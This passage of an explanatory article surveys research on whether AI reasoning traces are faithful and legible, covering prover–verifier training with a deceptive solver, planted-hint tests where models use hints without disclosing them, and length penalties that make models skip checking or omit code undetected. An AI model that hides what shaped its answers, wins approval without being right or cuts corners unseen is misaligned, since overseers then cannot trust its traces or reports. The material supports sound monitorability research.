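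But the honest solver remained less accurate than the model trained only on right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think they may have overstated it, because their solver had to use the same text to work out the answer and explain it. A developer could instead let one model reason however works best and train a second to turn the result into a readable proof. A reader could then check the proof without learning how the first model found the answer, so this would give up faithfulness for legibility. The team accepts this because, by their definition, a legible solution lets people verify the answer "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

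Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak solvers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier and solver were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the deceptive solver could predict its mistakes.

The evidence that legibility to a small model carries over to people is good for honest solutions but weak for deceptive ones. Contractors seemed to get worse at catching the deceptive solver's errors in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. The experiment also used only one set of easy problems with known answers. Those answers are probably essential, because in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, models learned to win approval without being right more often, and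 their errors became harder for people to find.

### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is harder to test than legibility because no one can directly observe what caused a model's answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define a faithful trace as one where the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt into the trace and from there to the answer. If a trace is unfaithful, some of that information bypasses the trace, which can still look plausible.

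The usual test creates a shortcut that the experimenter knows about. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular option. The experimenter keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and checks whether the trace discloses the hint:

faithfulness = switched answers whose trace discloses the hint / all switched answers

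If a hint makes a model switch on 200 of 1,000 questions and 60 of those traces disclose it, faithfulness is 30%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that didn't disclose a hint were longer on average than those that did, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

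Chua and Evans got a higher figure for the same DeepSeek model in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). When a remark about a Stanford professor changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training. As the gap between 39% and 59% illustrates, these numbers depend on the hints and on what counts as disclosure, so none of them is a fixed property of a model.

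The test also has two weaknesses that could make models look less faithful than they are. First, a model that answers the same question twice sometimes changes its answer by chance, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. Second, the hints are very easy to use. A model told that the answer is C can act on it without writing anything down, but it may need the trace to work through a long calculation. Traces could therefore be quite informative about hard reasoning even when a model scores low on planted hints.

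### Does rewarding right answers increase disclosure?

The commentary *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* reconstructs a plausible argument that if a faithful trace helps a model find the right answer, then rewarding right answers should make traces more faithful. The Anthropic team tested this by training Claude with outcome reward on difficult mathematics and coding problems that required more use of the trace, and repeating the hint test during training.

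Disclosure of hint use rose early in training, by a relative 63% on MMLU's knowledge questions and 41% on GPQA's harder science questions, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. If the rises are measured up to the plateau, disclosure started at roughly 17% and 14%, so the absolute gains were about 11 and 6 points. Outcome reward increased disclosure, but in most cases where the model used a hint, the trace still did not mention it.

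*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with verifiers can make traces more informative as a side effect. Problems of medium difficulty produced this gain, but excessively hard ones produced almost none. Allowing longer responses during training sometimes reduced the gain even when the model's performance improved, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether traces are becoming more informative.

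A model has less need to write down what it can work out internally, so if training rewards only right answers, the trace may omit part of the reasoning. Rewarding the trace itself for looking acceptable can also make it less informative.

### Do shorter traces leave out more?

A length penalty could help a reader by removing clutter from the trace. When Arora and Zanette asked the distilled 7-billion-parameter model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page, covering apples, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms, before answering 2. After training with their strongest length penalty (α = 0.4), the model identified the two numbers and added them in a few sentences.

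The penalty also removed some of the checking that a reader might want to see. On MATH500, the average number of verifications per response fell from 4.6 to 1.2 and the number of backtracks fell from 19.1 to 6.4, as counted by keywords such as "check" and "wait". Responses were only about 41% as long as before, which explains part of the decline, but verifications also fell per thousand tokens, from about 1.1 to 0.7.

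Shorter traces may also be less faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer thinking reveals more about a model's behavior to a monitor, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on the same research, lists length penalties among the reasons that traces may become less informative. Arora and Zanette tested whether brevity reduces faithfulness, using the Stanford professor hint on about 5,000 MMLU questions. Their software counted a hint as disclosed if the trace contained a word such as "Stanford" or "professor".

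| 7-billion-parameter model | Switched answers whose trace mentions the hint |
|---|---|
| Distilled model, before training | 62.2% |
| Trained with α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| Trained with α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| Trained with α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| Trained with α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

They concluded that compression generally makes models less faithful, though still much more faithful than a model without reasoning training. Faithfulness does not fall steadily as the penalty increases, since the lowest figure belongs to one of the milder penalties. The comparison also lacks a model trained with no penalty (α = 0), so some of the drop may come from the extra round of reinforcement learning.

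#### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

A 2026 replication found the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with the same length penalty and retested the distilled 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained. On all three, disclosure rose as the penalty got stronger, roughly in proportion to how much the traces had shrunk on MATH-500.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they count different things. The replication replaced keywords with an AI judge, which accepted a trace only if the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. These invented traces from a model that switched to C show the difference.

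| Trace | Mentions the hint | Relies on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor says C, and an expert is probably right, so C." | Yes | Yes |
| "The professor says C, but I should reason for myself. Option C fits best." | Yes | No |
| "Option C fits best." | No | No |

Penalized models could write fewer traces that only mention the hint and more that rely on it. Suppose that before training, out of 100 switched answers, 20 traces rely on the hint, 40 only mention it and 40 ignore it. After training, 35 rely on it, 15 only mention it and 50 ignore it. The share that mentions the hint falls from 60% to 50%, while the share that relies on it rises from 20% to 35%. Two researchers could both count correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether faithfulness improved, if one counts every trace that mentions the hint and the other counts only those that rely on it.

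The replication is good evidence that the definition explains the disagreement. When the researchers switched to the mention criterion and put the hint in a suitable place, their results agreed with the original ones, within the margin of error, for all but one model. Under the reliance criterion, disclosure in those same models rose with the penalty. Moving the hint to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

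Reliance is the better criterion for learning what produced the answer. If a model mentions the professor in its trace, writes that it will reason independently and then gives the professor's answer, the trace misleads the reader about why the model gave that answer. Mention may be enough for a reader who only needs a warning that the prompt contained something suspicious.

It isn't clear why a length penalty applied to mathematics should make a model disclose hints more often. Shorter traces already tend to be more faithful, so the trained models might just be writing more of them. To estimate how much this would explain, the researchers applied the original model's disclosure rate at each length to the new distribution of lengths. For the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, the change in length left about 59% of the rise in disclosure unexplained.

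A follow-up question gave a similar result. The researchers showed each model its trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input, then asked again with the question reversed to cancel out any tendency to answer yes. Among traces that had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the original model to identify it as a significant input. This held even when the penalized model was given a trace from the original model, so differences between the traces can't fully explain the result.

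#### Shortcuts in the work itself

The same researchers found that a length penalty can make a model less thorough. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model recited and checked the text word by word, and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. When asked to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

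With 100 attempts per model, a 10-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but the test used a single text with a single error. It also compared the penalized model with the model before any of this training, so the penalty may not have caused all of the drop. A reader can still see this shortcut, because the trace shows that the model went through the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word.

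In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a larger block of code and return the whole block. The most heavily penalized version often made the change correctly but stopped before copying the rest of the code, which needed no edits. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part did need editing, the model included it. An AI judge could not tell from the traces when the model was going to leave code out, so a reader would have had to check the code itself.

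### Predicting what the model will do next

Planted hints test whether a trace reveals one particular influence. Someone reading a trace to understand a decision may also want some idea of what the model would decide in a similar case. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how well traces provide this by asking other language models to predict the model's decision in such a case.

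One of their tasks is to predict from medical records whether a patient has diabetes. The predictor sees a patient's record and the tested model's answer, then guesses how that model will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the trace and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

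If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The team trained each of three models on competition mathematics with three kinds of length reward. The first used a fixed token limit, as in *ThinkPrune*, and the second used a target length given in the prompt, as in *L1*. The third compared each response with others to the same problem, as in Kimi k1.5. With three targets for the *L1* models, this gave 15 combinations, and the gain fell significantly in 11 of them. The table shows how much the results varied.

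| Model and length reward | Reduction in trace length | Gain, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | About 70% | 38.4%, about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, comparison with other responses | 75% | 32.7%, 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, comparison with other responses | 65% | 29.8%, 33.1% |

The fixed limit also shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and by 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing the gain, so a trace can be substantially shorter and still be as useful for prediction.

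Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. If a model answers the same question differently each time, a reader can't predict its next answer from any trace. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others, and in its traces it gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal levels. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

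Across the 15 combinations, the change in gain was strongly correlated with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in length (0.46). Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness is debatable, because even a complete account of how the model reached one answer would not predict its next one. But for a reader who relies on the trace to anticipate the model's decisions, the effect is the same as a loss of faithfulness.

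Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a test more like the one with the planted hint. The prompt either revealed what the user wanted to hear or, in a medical question, said that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Another AI model read only the trace and had to detect whether this had changed the answer. In most cases it did about as well after the models were trained as before, because they still acknowledged the influence in their much shorter traces. Admitting that a user's opinion mattered takes only a sentence, whereas explaining a diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. Detection got worse only under very heavy compression, and the size of the drop depended on how far a model's traces had shrunk from their original length, not on their final length.

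Even the untrained models' traces misled readers when the difference between two patients was enough to change the model's answer. In those cases, predictors who had read the first patient's trace were 2 to 3 points less accurate about the second patient than predictors who hadn't, because the trace made them expect the same answer again.
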